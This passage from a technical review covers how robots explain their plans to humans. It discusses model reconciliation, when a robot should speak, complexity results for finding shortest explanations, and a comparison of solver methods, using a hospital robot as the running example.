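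Zhang and Zakershahrak tested the squared cost difference on two rover problems, each with ten versions of the human's model. The progressive explanations were almost as short as the shortest ones but took about five times as long to find, averaging 160 seconds on the first problem and 183 on the second, compared with 34 and 32. They had a lower total change than the shortest explanations in four of the ten cases for the first problem and two of the ten for the second.

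The search is not guaranteed to find the best order, because it can overestimate the remaining change. It uses half the square of the remaining cost difference as its estimate, which the paper claims is never too high. However, four steps that each change the cost difference by 1 have a total squared change of 4, while the estimate is 0.5 × 4² = 8. Dividing the squared difference by the number of corrections still available would avoid overestimating.

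This first paper involved no human participants. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, collected people's own explanations and used them to learn which changes matter. They wrote the effort of moving from one model to the next as a weighted sum of features:

ρ(M, M′) = θ₁ψ₁(M, M′) + θ₂ψ₂(M, M′) + …

The features ψ include differences between the human's plans before and after a correction. The weights θ come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their choices.

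In the first task, participants helped someone escape from an office building after an earthquake by explaining, one fact at a time, what had changed. The researchers learned the weights from 66 responses and tested them on 27 others from new scenarios. The learned order matched 23 of the 27.

The second task was an escape from a damaged nuclear plant, where participants reported which locations were dangerous. Two measures of how much the plan's actions change had weights of 0.44 and 0.46, while the cost difference had a weight of 0.04. The researchers attribute the low cost weight to the task's simple costs. Even so, the result suggests that the measure in the 2019 experiments may be a poor guide to how people order their explanations.

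New participants then played the person trying to escape. They received the warnings in the learned order, in a random order, or in order of distance from the starting point.

| Order | Correct plans | Workload (TLX) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 | 42 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 | 58 |

The reduction in workload was statistically significant, but the evidence on correct plans is weaker. An exact test of the learned order against the random one gives a p-value of about 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used only 87 of 163 responses, and the groups are so unequal that the exclusions may have affected some more than others.

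Zakershahrak and colleagues conclude that people revise their plans while listening instead of waiting for the explanation to end. The weights support this only indirectly, because they describe the order that explainers chose. The test with listeners is more direct, but it shows only that the order affected them.

Some facts may be better explained together. *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) extends this work to explanations that group corrections with the same purpose and give details only where the human needs them.

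### Evidence on timing from other robots

Recent studies suggest that robots should explain what surprises people and otherwise say little. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked people about a robot that helps clean a kitchen. Participants wanted explanations in surprising situations, and preferred short ones that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances behind its decision. The researchers therefore propose one algorithm to identify surprising actions and another to construct the explanations.

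Even a well-timed explanation may take time to have an effect. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but recovered better over time if the robot had explained.

More frequent messages are not necessarily better. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a robot guide dog that describes obstacles and turns in phrases of up to eight words. Participants generally rated messages about obstacles and the route higher when they came every 3 seconds than when similar messages came every 2 seconds. The more frequent messages also drew on four camera frames instead of one, so frequency may not explain the difference. Only 12 people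 took part, ten of them sighted and wearing eye masks.

*Timing the Message* (2025) points out that time spent on communication can delay an urgent response, and that earlier work had concentrated on relevance and fluency rather than timing. The hospital planner could represent this by making c higher when the robot speaks while the human is treating a patient.

### Deciding during the task whether to speak

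Some planners account for what the human will find out without being told. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) describes one that communicates only if a difference in beliefs matters to the task. In a cooking example, the human is unsure whether there is salt in the pot, so the robot tells them. In another case, the human's initial belief would lead to an invalid plan, but the planner predicts they will see the facts for themselves in time, so the robot stays silent.

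The planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* also handles cases where the human leaves for a while to do part of the task elsewhere. It tracks when the human is present to see the robot's progress, so it can estimate what they will believe in each possible course of events and choose the right moment to communicate.

These planners base their decision on relevance, but the hospital robot could also calculate whether waiting is worthwhile. Giving n at the start costs c. If the robot waits until the junction, there is a probability q that the human will see on the camera that North is clear. If they don't, the robot has to give n there, but with probability r it has no signal and the human is left with a surprise that costs w. The expected cost of waiting is

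(1 − q) × ((1 − r) × c + r × w).

With c = 1, w = 4 and q = 0.5, the expected cost of waiting is 0.65 if the signal fails one time in ten, so the robot should wait. If the signal fails half the time, the expected cost of waiting is 1.25, and the robot should give n before it leaves the storeroom.

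## How hard the problem is

When the two models differ in ten ways, a search over the human's possible models can take more than an hour. Better algorithms may shorten the search, but some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Complexity theory describes such difficulty by how the time or memory a program needs grows with the length of the problem's description.

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so the problem of finding the shortest explanation is restated as whether an explanation with k corrections exists. Ordinary planning has similar questions. The university course *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) distinguishes plan existence (is there a plan?) from bounded-cost plan existence (is there a plan within a given cost?).

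### Choices, replies and memory

A question is in the class P if a program can answer it in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Four larger classes matter here:

- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Can the robot reach the ward in at most ten actions?" is in NP because a list of the actions is such a proof.
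- **coNP** contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this plan the shortest?" is in coNP because any shorter plan proves that it is not.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains questions of the form "Is there a choice such that no reply defeats it?" The choice and the reply must both be short, and a program must be able to check in polynomial time whether the reply defeats the choice.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

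Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and coNP, and PSPACE contains Σ₂ᵖ. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but most researchers believe they do. A question is *complete* for a class, and so among the hardest in it, if it belongs to the class and a program can translate every other question in the class into it in polynomial time.

The standard complete problem for Σ₂ᵖ is deciding whether a logical formula of the form "there is an x such that for every y ..." is true. For example, "there is an x such that for every y, (x and y) or (x and not y)" is true, because making x true works whatever y is. "There is an x such that for every y, x and y" is false, because "x and y" is false whenever y is false, whatever x is.

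Adding more turns ("there is a choice such that for every reply there is another choice ...") produces further classes, which together form the polynomial hierarchy. Some results below hold unless this hierarchy collapses, meaning that beyond some point extra turns produce no new classes. Most researchers would find a collapse very surprising.

### Four questions about plans and explanations

| Question | Difficulty |
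|---|---|
| Does the robot's optimal plan have any complete explanation? | always yes |
| Does it have one with k corrections? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are there a plan and corrections such that the plan is valid for both the robot and the human? | PSPACE-complete |
| Are there a plan and corrections, within a cost limit, such that the plan is valid for the robot and looks optimal to the human? | PSPACE-complete (derived below) |

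Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) established the first two answers in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*. They assume that every action costs 1, so a plan's cost is its length. The hospital fits this assumption if we divide each corridor into stretches that cost 1, which makes North six actions long and Middle five.

The answer to the first question is always "yes", because the full list of differences between the models is a complete explanation. Writing out that list takes time proportional to the size of the models, and only finding a shorter explanation is hard.

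### Why a shortest explanation is no harder than Σ₂ᵖ

Showing that a question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ requires proving that it belongs to the class and that it is as hard as any question in it. The proof of membership treats the explanation, a set of k corrections, as the choice and a shorter plan as the reply. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan π works in the corrected model and no plan with fewer actions does.

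In the hospital, with k = 2, the choice {n, b} loses to the reply "Middle", which takes five actions while North takes six. No reply beats {n, m}. The critic may try any sequence of up to five actions, but none reaches the ward, because the human now knows that Middle is blocked and still believes the East door is locked. A program can check a single reply quickly by carrying out its actions one by one.

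Sreedharan and colleagues write this as a logical formula:

∃X, Z ∀Y: φ₁(X) ∧ ¬φ₂(X, Y) ∧ φ₃(X, Z).

- X describes the explanation. It has k true-or-false variables for each possible correction, one for each of k steps at which the robot could give it. In the hospital with k = 2, that makes 2 × 4 = 8 variables.
- φ₁ forbids giving two corrections at the same step.
- Y describes a possible rival plan with at most |π| − 1 actions, and φ₂ is true if it reaches the goal in the corrected model.
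- Z describes the execution of π, and φ₃ is true if π reaches the goal in the corrected model.

φ₂ and φ₃ are built with a standard method for turning a planning problem with a fixed number of steps into logic. The encoding has a variable for every fact and every action at each step, and clauses that ensure the variables describe a real execution. For example, a fact can become true only if an action adds it, and two actions can't happen at once.

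The corrections then determine which clauses apply. A clause that represents a false belief applies unless the robot corrects that belief at one of the k steps, and a clause that represents a missing fact or feature applies only if the robot supplies it. One formula of polynomial size can therefore cover every possible corrected model.

### Exactly k or at most k

The 2022 paper requires an explanation with exactly k corrections, but its printed formula enforces only "at most k". Nothing in φ₁ requires the robot to give a correction at every step or stops it from giving the same one twice. For the hospital example with k = 5, the correct answer under the definition is "no", because there are only four possible corrections. The formula is still true, since the robot can give n and m and then stay silent for three steps.

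This doesn't undermine the theorem. Extra clauses can require one correction at every step and forbid repeats, and the argument about choices and replies works for either version. Trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on also gives the first "yes" at the same length in both versions.

"At most k" makes searching easier because a "yes" for one k means a "yes" for every larger k. A program can start in the middle and repeatedly halve the remaining range. With ten differences, this finds the shortest length in at most four questions.

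### Why it is as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ

For the other half of the proof, Sreedharan and colleagues take any formula of the form "there is an X such that for every Y, φ" and build two models and a plan from it. The plan has an explanation of a certain length exactly when the formula is true. A fast method for finding shortest explanations could therefore be used to solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ quickly.

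The formula φ must be a series of alternatives joined by "or", each made of three conditions joined by "and". The example above, (x and y) or (x and not y), has only two conditions in each alternative, but repeating one of them makes three without changing when the formula is true.

The construction gives the human a choice between a slow way to reach the goal, which is the robot's plan, and a quick way that works only if φ is false. In other words, the quick way is the critic's reply. For φ to be false, both alternatives must fail:

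- "x and y" fails if x is false or y is false.
- "x and not y" fails if x is false or y is true.

The example uses these actions, where s is a fact that is true at the start and g is the goal:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Set y | s | adds y |
| Check 1, two versions | x is false, or y is false | adds c₁, deletes s |
| Check 2, two versions | x is false, or y is true | adds c₂, deletes s |
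| Quick finish, two versions | c₁ and c₂, and either d₁ or d₂ | adds g |
| Fill 1, 2, 3 and 4 | none | each adds one of p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ |
| Slow finish | p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ | adds g |

The two models differ only in their initial states. In the robot's model, x and s are true. In the human's model, s and two dummy facts, d₁ and d₂, are true. The three possible corrections are telling the human that x is true, that d₁ is false, and that d₂ is false.

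The robot's plan consists of the four fill actions and the slow finish. It is optimal in the robot's model because both versions of the quick finish need a dummy fact that the robot knows to be false.

With k = 1, the robot has three choices:

- It can say that x is true. Check 1 then needs y to be false and check 2 needs y to be true. The critic could do check 1 first and set y afterwards, except that the check deletes s, and setting y requires s. No quick plan exists, so the five-action plan is optimal.
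- It can say that d₁ is false. The human still thinks x is false, so the critic can do check 1, check 2 and the quick finish with d₂. That plan has only three actions.
- It can say that d₂ is false, and the critic can do the same with d₁.

Only the first choice works, just as the formula is true only when x is true. There are four fill actions because the slow plan must always be longer than any quick one. A quick plan may need to set every variable in Y, do one check for each alternative and then finish. If φ has N alternatives, that makes |Y| + N + 1 actions, or four here. The construction uses the same number of fill actions, so the slow plan always has one more action than that.

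The dummy facts let the robot make exactly |X| corrections, as the definition requires, even if it makes only some of the variables in X true. It can use the remaining corrections on dummies. There are |X| + 1 dummies, so at least one is always left for the quick finish.

Suppose instead that the formula is "there is an x such that for every y, x and y are both true", which is false. Whatever the robot says about x, the critic can leave y false, which makes the single check succeed, and then use the quick finish. The robot can prevent this only by removing both dummies, so the shortest explanation has two corrections and the answer for k = 1 is "no".

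The models in this proof differ only in their initial states, so the problem is hard even without errors about how actions work. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) show in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that a program can convert the general problem into one where only the initial states differ. The program adds a switch to the initial state for each disputed feature, much like the switches used for self-explaining plans.

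One theorem in their paper states that the version with different initial states is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if actions have conditional effects, but the section on related work says that membership in Σ₂ᵖ "still has to be established". The theorem appears to be right. A program can check a plan with conditional effects by carrying it out step by step, so the argument about choices and replies still applies.

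### What else the construction implies

The 2022 paper does not discuss explanations that are nearly the shortest, but a small change to its construction shows that they can be just as hard to find. Suppose the example had 100 dummy facts instead of two, with a quick finish for each. One correction is then enough if the formula is true, but the robot has to remove all 100 dummy facts if it is false.

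In general, with n variables in X and D dummies, the shortest explanation has at most n corrections if the formula is true and exactly D if it is false. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm never returned an explanation more than ten times as long as necessary. With more than 10n dummies, the length of its answer would show whether the formula is true. Such an algorithm can therefore exist only if P = NP, and the same holds for any other fixed factor. A method that accepts longer explanations to save time may do well on typical problems, but it can't guarantee both speed and a reasonably short explanation.

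If the robot's plan is not optimal for the robot, like South in the hospital, it may have no complete explanation, so the first question in the table is no longer trivial. A similar change, replacing the dummies with a single fact d that is true in both models, shows how hard that question becomes. The robot can now tell the human about any of the variables in X, but it can't take away the quick finish. An explanation that works exists if and only if the formula is true. Deciding whether a compromise plan can be made to look optimal is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with no limit on the number of corrections.

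Deciding whether a lasting explanation with at most k corrections exists is also in Σ₂ᵖ. For a minimally monotonic explanation (MME), the robot's plan must stay optimal whatever further corrections the human hears. The critic can refute a proposed explanation by giving further true corrections that make the robot's plan look impossible, or by giving such corrections along with a shorter plan that works after them. The corrections and the plan are both short and easy to check, so the problem has the form that Σ₂ᵖ requires. This puts an upper limit on the difficulty, but doesn't show that finding an MME is as hard as the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

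### Why it helps to have the plan already

Ordinary planning is PSPACE-complete, so explaining a plan is easier than finding one unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Explaining is easier because the robot's plan is part of the input, written out action by action, and the explanation only has to account for shorter plans that the human might prefer.

Without a limit on their length, plans can be extremely long. Twenty facts allow about a million states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through most of them. A planner can still work with little memory, because it needs to store only the current state and the number of steps so far. But a plan that long can't serve as a short proof that one exists.

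The complexity of deciding whether there is a plan with at most k actions depends on how k is written. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing it. In binary, a million takes only 20 digits, so a short question can allow a very long plan, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. In unary, which uses one mark for each unit, a million takes a million marks. A plan of that length is then no longer than the question, and the problem is NP-complete.

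Writing out the plan has the same effect as writing a number in unary. Explaining a plan is harder than finding one within the same length limit, again unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A short plan can be checked directly, but an explanation must also hold up against every alternative plan.

The same contrast appears in testing whether a plan is optimal, which the explanation planners do repeatedly. Lin and colleagues show that this test is coNP-complete if the plan is given and PSPACE-complete if only its length is given. Checking that a given plan works is in P.

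High action costs can make the problem as hard as general planning. Any planning problem in which every action costs 1 can be given a shortcut, an extra action that reaches the goal directly but costs more than the number of states. Even an enormous cost takes few digits to write. The one-action plan that uses the shortcut is optimal only if the original problem has no solution, so testing its optimality is as hard as planning. Explaining such a plan is also PSPACE-complete. The Σ₂ᵖ result therefore depends on unit costs, or at least on costs small enough that every cheaper plan is reasonably short.

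A plan is within a stated distance of optimal if no other plan would save more than that amount. Lin and colleagues prove that checking this has the same complexity as checking whether the plan is optimal.

Limiting explanations to a short length does make the problem easier. If k is a fixed number, such as 3, the number of possible explanations grows only polynomially with the number of differences. With ten differences, there are 176 sets of up to three corrections. To prove that none of them works, it is enough to list one successful objection to each, and that list is still short, so the question is in coNP, like the optimality test. This may explain why searching one model after another has been practical on benchmarks where a few corrections were enough, and why the optimality test took so much of the time.

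### Repairing a model is easier

Some related problems involve changing a model so that a plan works, without requiring the plan to be optimal. In *Change the World* (2021), Lin and Bercher study the case where a person gives a planning system a sequence of actions that should be a solution but isn't one in the system's model. They ask whether at most k changes to the actions' preconditions and effects would make the sequence executable.

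The answer depends on which changes are allowed:

| Allowed changes | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Remove preconditions, remove delete effects, or both | P |
| Add new add effects, with or without the other changes | NP-complete |

If the person may only remove preconditions, a program can go through the sequence and remove each unsatisfied one. Every removal is necessary, so the program has no choices to make. Adding effects is harder because an action may occur several times, and a change to it applies to every occurrence. Suppose several steps fail because a door is shut. Making "ring the bell" open the door might repair three of these steps, while making "swipe the card" open it might repair one of those three and two others. Choosing the fewest changes that repair every step amounts to set cover, the NP-complete problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible.

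None of these questions reaches Σ₂ᵖ because the proposed changes are themselves a sufficient proof. A program can check them by carrying out the plan and seeing whether it works, without also having to rule out counterexamples. The same would be true of explanations that only had to make a given plan look possible. Unlike an explanation, a repair can also include changes that are false according to the robot's model.

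Repairing a planning model can be harder when the corrected model must forbid some plans. In *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, Lin and Bercher consider hierarchical models, which break large tasks into smaller ones. A modeller lists plans that the corrected model must allow and others that it must forbid. The complexity of finding suitable corrections ranges from NP to Σ₂ᵖ, depending on the details of the problem.

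### Finding the plan and the corrections together

The remaining two questions in the table don't start with a plan. Sreedharan and colleagues proved in 2019 that expectation-aware planning, in which the plan only has to be valid for both parties, is PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as ordinary planning because ordinary planning is the special case where the two models are the same. It is no harder because their translation turns it into a single planning problem of about the same size.

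A solution exists exactly when the robot's own planning problem has one, because the robot can always tell the human everything. The choice between plans and corrections affects whether a solution exists only when the total cost is limited.

This question is in a higher complexity class than explaining a given plan, even though it doesn't require the plan to look optimal. It is harder because it requires finding the plan, which may be exponentially long.

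Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a version in which the plan must look optimal to the human, but they state no complexity for it. With a limit B on the total cost, the question is whether there are a plan π and an explanation E such that:

- π is valid in M_R;
- π is optimal in M_H + E;
- C(π, M_R) + c × |E| ≤ B.

This problem is PSPACE-complete too. The following argument is a derivation from standard results and not a theorem from their paper. A program with limited memory can answer the question like this:

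1. Go through the sets of corrections one at a time, keeping only the current set in memory.
2. For the current set E, work out C_min(M_H + E), the lowest cost of any plan in the human's corrected model. This takes a series of questions of the form "Is there a plan with a cost of at most L?", each of which needs only polynomial memory.
3. Look for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal in both models at once, has exactly that cost in M_H + E, and keeps the total within B. At each step, the program has to remember only the current state in each model and the costs so far.
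4. If such a sequence exists, answer "yes". Otherwise, erase everything except the current set and go on to the next one. If no sets are left, answer "no".

Step 3 requires guessing which action to take next. This is allowed because, by Savitch's theorem, a program that guesses and uses polynomial memory can be replaced by one that doesn't guess and still uses only polynomial memory. Storing the cost also takes only polynomial memory. A shortest suitable sequence never has to repeat a pair of states, so its length is at most exponential and its cost can be written in polynomially many digits.

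In the hospital, four bits are enough to record which corrections the program is trying, and 14 bits record the seven facts in each of the two models. When the program tries {m}, it finds that the human's lowest possible cost is 9 and that South reaches the ward in both models at that cost. If c = 4 and B = 13, the answer is "yes", because the total is exactly 13.

The problem is also at least as hard as ordinary planning. If the two models are the same and B is very large, the question is whether the robot has any plan, since the cheapest plan will look optimal without an explanation. The same reasoning applies to MEGA's objective, because a program can first compute C_min(M_R) and then calculate the deviation cost.

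The procedure is impractical because it saves memory by repeating work and may have to try all 2^|Δ| sets of corrections. MEGA instead keeps a queue of models, which can take exponential memory but avoids examining the same model twice. The result does show that requiring optimality doesn't put the joint problem in a higher complexity class than ordinary planning.

Explicable planning, where the robot gives no corrections, is PSPACE-complete by the same argument with E fixed as the empty set. This holds whether the plan only has to be valid in both models or must also be optimal in the human's model. Explicable planning is therefore no easier in the worst case than planning that combines compliance with explanation.

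The problem is easier if plans have to be short. Suppose every action costs 1 and the robot's plan may have at most T actions, with T written in unary. The choice is then a plan together with its corrections, and the reply is a shorter plan that works in the corrected model. Both are short, so the joint problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. It is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because the construction with the slow and quick plans still works. Every plan in the robot's model has to use the slow finish, so the robot cannot avoid the formula by choosing a different plan. For short plans, choosing the plan and the explanation together is therefore in the same complexity class as explaining a given plan.

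Stackelberg planning, a game-like form of planning, follows the same pattern. One player acts first and tries to leave the other with no way to reach a goal. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) shows that this is in general no harder than classical planning, but Sreedharan and Bercher report that it too becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the plans have a fixed size. The first player corresponds to the explainer and the second to the critic.

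Epistemic planning is undecidable in its most general form, but some special cases are easier. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, study tasks in which actions change only what agents know, and whether an action is possible depends only on facts about the world. These tasks are decidable and have been proven to need at most exponential memory. They become PSPACE-complete or NP-complete when the graphs that describe the actions have a simple enough shape.

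## Faster solvers for the shortest explanation

A program that looks for a shortest explanation of a given plan has to choose a few corrections to the human's model and check that no shorter plan works in the corrected model. The original method is a breadth-first search over models, which tries explanations in order of length and solves a new planning problem for each one. Sreedharan and Bercher complain that most work on model reconciliation still relies on it. In 2026 they tested it against three alternatives, one based on logic and two that translate the whole question into a different kind of planning problem.

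All four methods start from a plan the robot has already chosen and assume that every action costs 1, so the hospital's corridors again consist of stretches that cost 1 each. North takes six actions, Middle five, South nine and East three.

### Learning from each failed explanation

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* replaces the planner with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements all true. Each model becomes a knowledge base, a list of statements about which facts hold and which actions happen at each step. A plan with n actions is optimal if it reaches the goal at step n and no sequence of actions reaches it earlier.

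Suppose the human sees two shortcuts to the ward. One uses stretches p and q, the other uses q and r, and all three stretches are actually blocked. The program could find the shortest explanation like this:

1. With no corrections, the solver finds the shortcut through p and q. Every explanation must therefore mention p or q, so the program records the set {p, q}.
2. The program picks a smallest selection of corrections that includes something from every recorded set, say {p}. The solver now finds the shortcut through q and r, so the program records {q, r}.
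3. The smallest selection with something from both sets is {q}. The solver finds no shortcut, and the program stops.

A selection that includes something from every set is called a hitting set. The result is as short as possible because every working explanation must hit all the recorded sets, and no smaller selection does. In breadth-first search, by contrast, a failure rules out only the explanation that was tried.

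To find a new set to record, the program starts with the corrections it has just tried and adds as many others as it can without ruling out every shorter plan. The corrections it has to leave out form the set.

The 2021 experiments compared this method with the 2017 model-space search on 12 problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages and driving a rover. When the human's model lacked several preconditions and effects of every action, the explanations contained five to eight items. The older search solved none of the 12 problems within 25 minutes in this test, while the new method took between 0.2 and 137 seconds. When the human's model lacked only one precondition of each action, both methods usually took a few seconds or less. The new method was slower on one block-stacking problem, where the human's model lacked one precondition and one effect of each action. It took 125 seconds,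 and the older search took 9.5.

### Whether the logical version is the same problem

In their 2022 paper on complexity, Sreedharan and colleagues objected that the hitting-set method does not solve the original problem exactly. One reason is that it removes statements from the human's knowledge base only if the two knowledge bases contradict each other, so it has no general way to remove a false rule.

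Suppose the human wrongly thinks that ringing a bell in the storeroom opens a hatch to the ward, and the robot's plan doesn't involve the bell. Both knowledge bases can be true at once as long as nobody rings the bell, so the program finds no contradiction and keeps the false rule. In a similar example, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that a shorter plan will then always remain.

That conclusion seems too strong. The robot can add its own rule that nothing opens the hatch, and in classical logic, adding a statement never cancels a conclusion that already follows. But a human who believes both rules must conclude that ringing the bell is impossible, when in fact it just doesn't open the hatch. This correction therefore differs from model reconciliation, where the human would stop believing in the false effect.

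Sreedharan and colleagues also object that the method makes the plan valid first and deals with optimality afterwards. Suppose the human wrongly thinks that the robot needs light to go by North, and doesn't know that an earlier action in the plan switches the lights on. Correcting either mistake makes the plan look possible to the human. But the human may also think that light is all the robot needs to take a shortcut. Telling them about the lights then makes the shortcut look possible too, and the robot has to give another correction to rule it out. A program that considers only validity at first may still choose the correction about the lights.

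When *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* applies its algorithm to planning, it tests optimality using only the statements that both knowledge bases share and the corrections chosen so far, so it leaves open any disputed fact the robot hasn't mentioned. In the hospital example, the robot explains North by first giving n, which makes the plan possible. It then has to give m, because Middle might be clear, and b, because East might be both clear and unlocked. The result is {n, m, b}, although {n, m} is enough for a human who thinks the East door is locked.

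This longer explanation is the minimally monotonic explanation (MME). If the models differ only in their initial states, the method should always find an MME, because leaving a fact open covers both what the human believes now and what they might learn later. The paper describes its shortest explanations as equivalent to minimally complete explanations (MCEs), but also compares them to MMEs. Only the comparison to MMEs fits the hospital example.

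*A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, April 2022), a longer journal article, addresses one of the objections, though it doesn't answer them directly. Its main algorithm looks for a single explanation that makes the plan valid and rules out every shorter plan, so it no longer separates the two tasks. Like breadth-first search, it examines explanations in order of cost, but it checks them with logic instead of a planner.

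Vasileiou and colleagues say that their approach can also correct a human's mistaken expectations. This is true for direct contradictions, such as "Middle is clear". But the human still gives up only statements that would make their updated knowledge base inconsistent, so they could keep the false rule about the bell.

The two approaches also measure length differently. In an example from Vasileiou and colleagues, the human doesn't know about the action of switching off a generator. In a planning model, this takes two corrections, one precondition and one effect. The logical explanation needs eight statements, four for each of two time steps. Lengths are easier to compare when the models differ only in their initial states, because each disputed fact then corresponds to one statement.

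### A leader who explains and a follower who objects

Sreedharan and Bercher use Stackelberg planning to represent an explanation and the search for a counterexample in a single planning problem. The leader, who acts first, gives the explanation, and the follower then tries to refute it. The problem contains two copies of the human's initial state:

1. The leader gives up to k corrections, each of which changes both copies.
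2. The leader ends the explanation and carries out the robot's plan π in the first copy.
3. If the leader did not complete π, or if π did not reach the goal, the follower wins immediately.
4. The follower can also win by reaching the goal in the second copy with at most |π| − 1 actions.

If the follower cannot win, the leader's corrections make π optimal for the human. The translation enforces the limits with a fixed number of extra facts that work like tokens. Each correction or follower action uses up one token, and no action creates more.

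In the hospital, π is the six-action trip by North, so the follower may take up to five actions. These are some of the leader's choices with k = 2:

| Corrections | Leader's trip by North | Follower's response |
|---|---|---|
| n, b | reaches the ward | goes by Middle in five actions |
| m, b | cannot start, because North looks blocked | wins because the leader did not complete the plan |
| n, m | reaches the ward | cannot win |

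With k = 1, the follower can defeat every choice. A program can therefore find the shortest explanation by trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Sreedharan and Bercher show that the translation stays fairly small. The hospital has 23 stretches of corridor, so the follower needs 5 × 23 = 115 driving actions, one for each pair of stretch and token, and two actions for claiming victory. With k = 2, the leader needs 15 actions, of which eight give corrections, one ends the explanation and six carry out the plan. The solver may still take a long time, even on a small problem.

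### Actions with uncertain outcomes

The other translation uses fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action can have several outcomes and the actual outcome is observable. A solution is a policy, which specifies an action for each state that may arise. A strong policy reaches the goal whatever the outcomes.

Sreedharan and Bercher keep the leader's actions but replace the follower with |π| − 1 uncertain actions. Each uncertain action has one outcome for every ordinary action in the planning problem. Each outcome applies its ordinary action in the second copy if possible there, and otherwise records a failure. A final check succeeds if π reached the goal and the uncertain sequence either failed or did not reach it.

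The planner can choose the corrections but not the outcomes, so a strong policy has to work for every sequence of |π| − 1 actions. In the hospital, each uncertain action has 23 outcomes, so five such actions allow 23⁵ = 6,436,343 sequences. A planner can group sequences that lead to the same state, but it still has to consider far more possibilities than a follower who needs to find only one successful reply.

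The definitions as printed seem to need two additions. The first is a requirement that every uncertain action take place before the final check. Without it, a planner could skip these actions and accept any explanation that makes π valid. The second is a "do nothing" outcome for uncertain actions. If the human thinks that East is clear and unlocked, East takes only three actions. Without this outcome, the remaining two uncertain actions would have to attempt something impossible, and the whole sequence would count as a failure.

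FOND planning is harder in the worst case than Stackelberg planning, but researchers have spent much longer developing FOND planners. Sreedharan and Bercher wanted to see whether better planners would make up for the added difficulty.

### The 2026 comparison

The test used 20 planning problems, five each from four standard domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages by truck (Driverlog), planetary exploration (Rover) and air travel (Zenotravel). The robot's model was the original problem. For each problem, Sreedharan and Bercher created five human models by randomly adding or deleting five facts in the initial state, which gave 100 explanation problems. Each method had 30 minutes per problem.

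Each cell below gives the number of problems solved out of 25, followed by the range of average times in seconds across the domain's five planning problems. The times include only the problems the method solved.

| Domain | Breadth-first search | Stackelberg | Hitting sets | FOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 25; 9–16 | 25; 1.5–7 | 25; 1.4–3 | 10; 56–771 |
| Driverlog | 25; 3–50 | 25; 4–19 | 25; 5–455 | 3; 7 |
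| Rover | 25; 2–19 | 25; 0.9–30 | 15; 10–52 | 0 |
| Zenotravel | 25; 5–50 | 25; 0.2–328 | 5; 130 | 5; 0.2 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 70 | 18 |

Sreedharan and Bercher conclude that Stackelberg planning has a clear advantage over the other translations. It was far more reliable than FOND planning and solved 30 problems that the hitting-set method did not. But the old breadth-first search also solved every problem. Its average time was lower than Stackelberg planning's on 10 of the 20 planning problems, and it was the fastest of all four methods on those 10. Hitting sets were fastest on five, Stackelberg planning on four and FOND planning on one.

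The paper attributes the success of breadth-first search to short explanations, which averaged between 1.0 and 3.6 corrections. In Blocksworld, which had the longest explanations, breadth-first search was slower than both Stackelberg planning and hitting sets.

The small number of differences must also have helped breadth-first search. Five disputed facts allow only 2⁵ = 32 human models, so it never had to test more than that. With ten differences, the exact search in the 2017 experiments sometimes took almost two hours. The 2026 test therefore doesn't show which method would be best on the problems that most need a faster method.

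The size of the planning problem also affected the methods differently. On the last Blocksworld problem, which has 84 actions, hitting sets took 3 seconds on average, Stackelberg planning 6 and breadth-first search 16. On the last Zenotravel problem, which has 12,512 actions, breadth-first search took 50 seconds and Stackelberg planning 328, while the other two methods solved nothing. The Stackelberg translation copies every action for each step that the follower may take. For a seven-action plan, which is about the average length for Zenotravel, the follower would have 6 × 12,512 = 75,072 actions. The logical encoding also has a separate variable for every action at every step, which probably explains why the hitting-set method failed on the largest problems.

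Stackelberg planning did have more predictable run times. On one Driverlog problem, it averaged 19 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds across the five human models, while breadth-first search averaged 50 seconds with a standard deviation of 99. The more consistent method might suit a robot that has to explain itself by a deadline, even on problems where it is slower on average.

The figures for hitting sets may not be comparable with those for the other methods. If the program follows the published planning version of the algorithm, it searched for lasting explanations, which can be longer than the ones the other methods searched for. The results give one minimum explanation length for each planning problem, not one for each method, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

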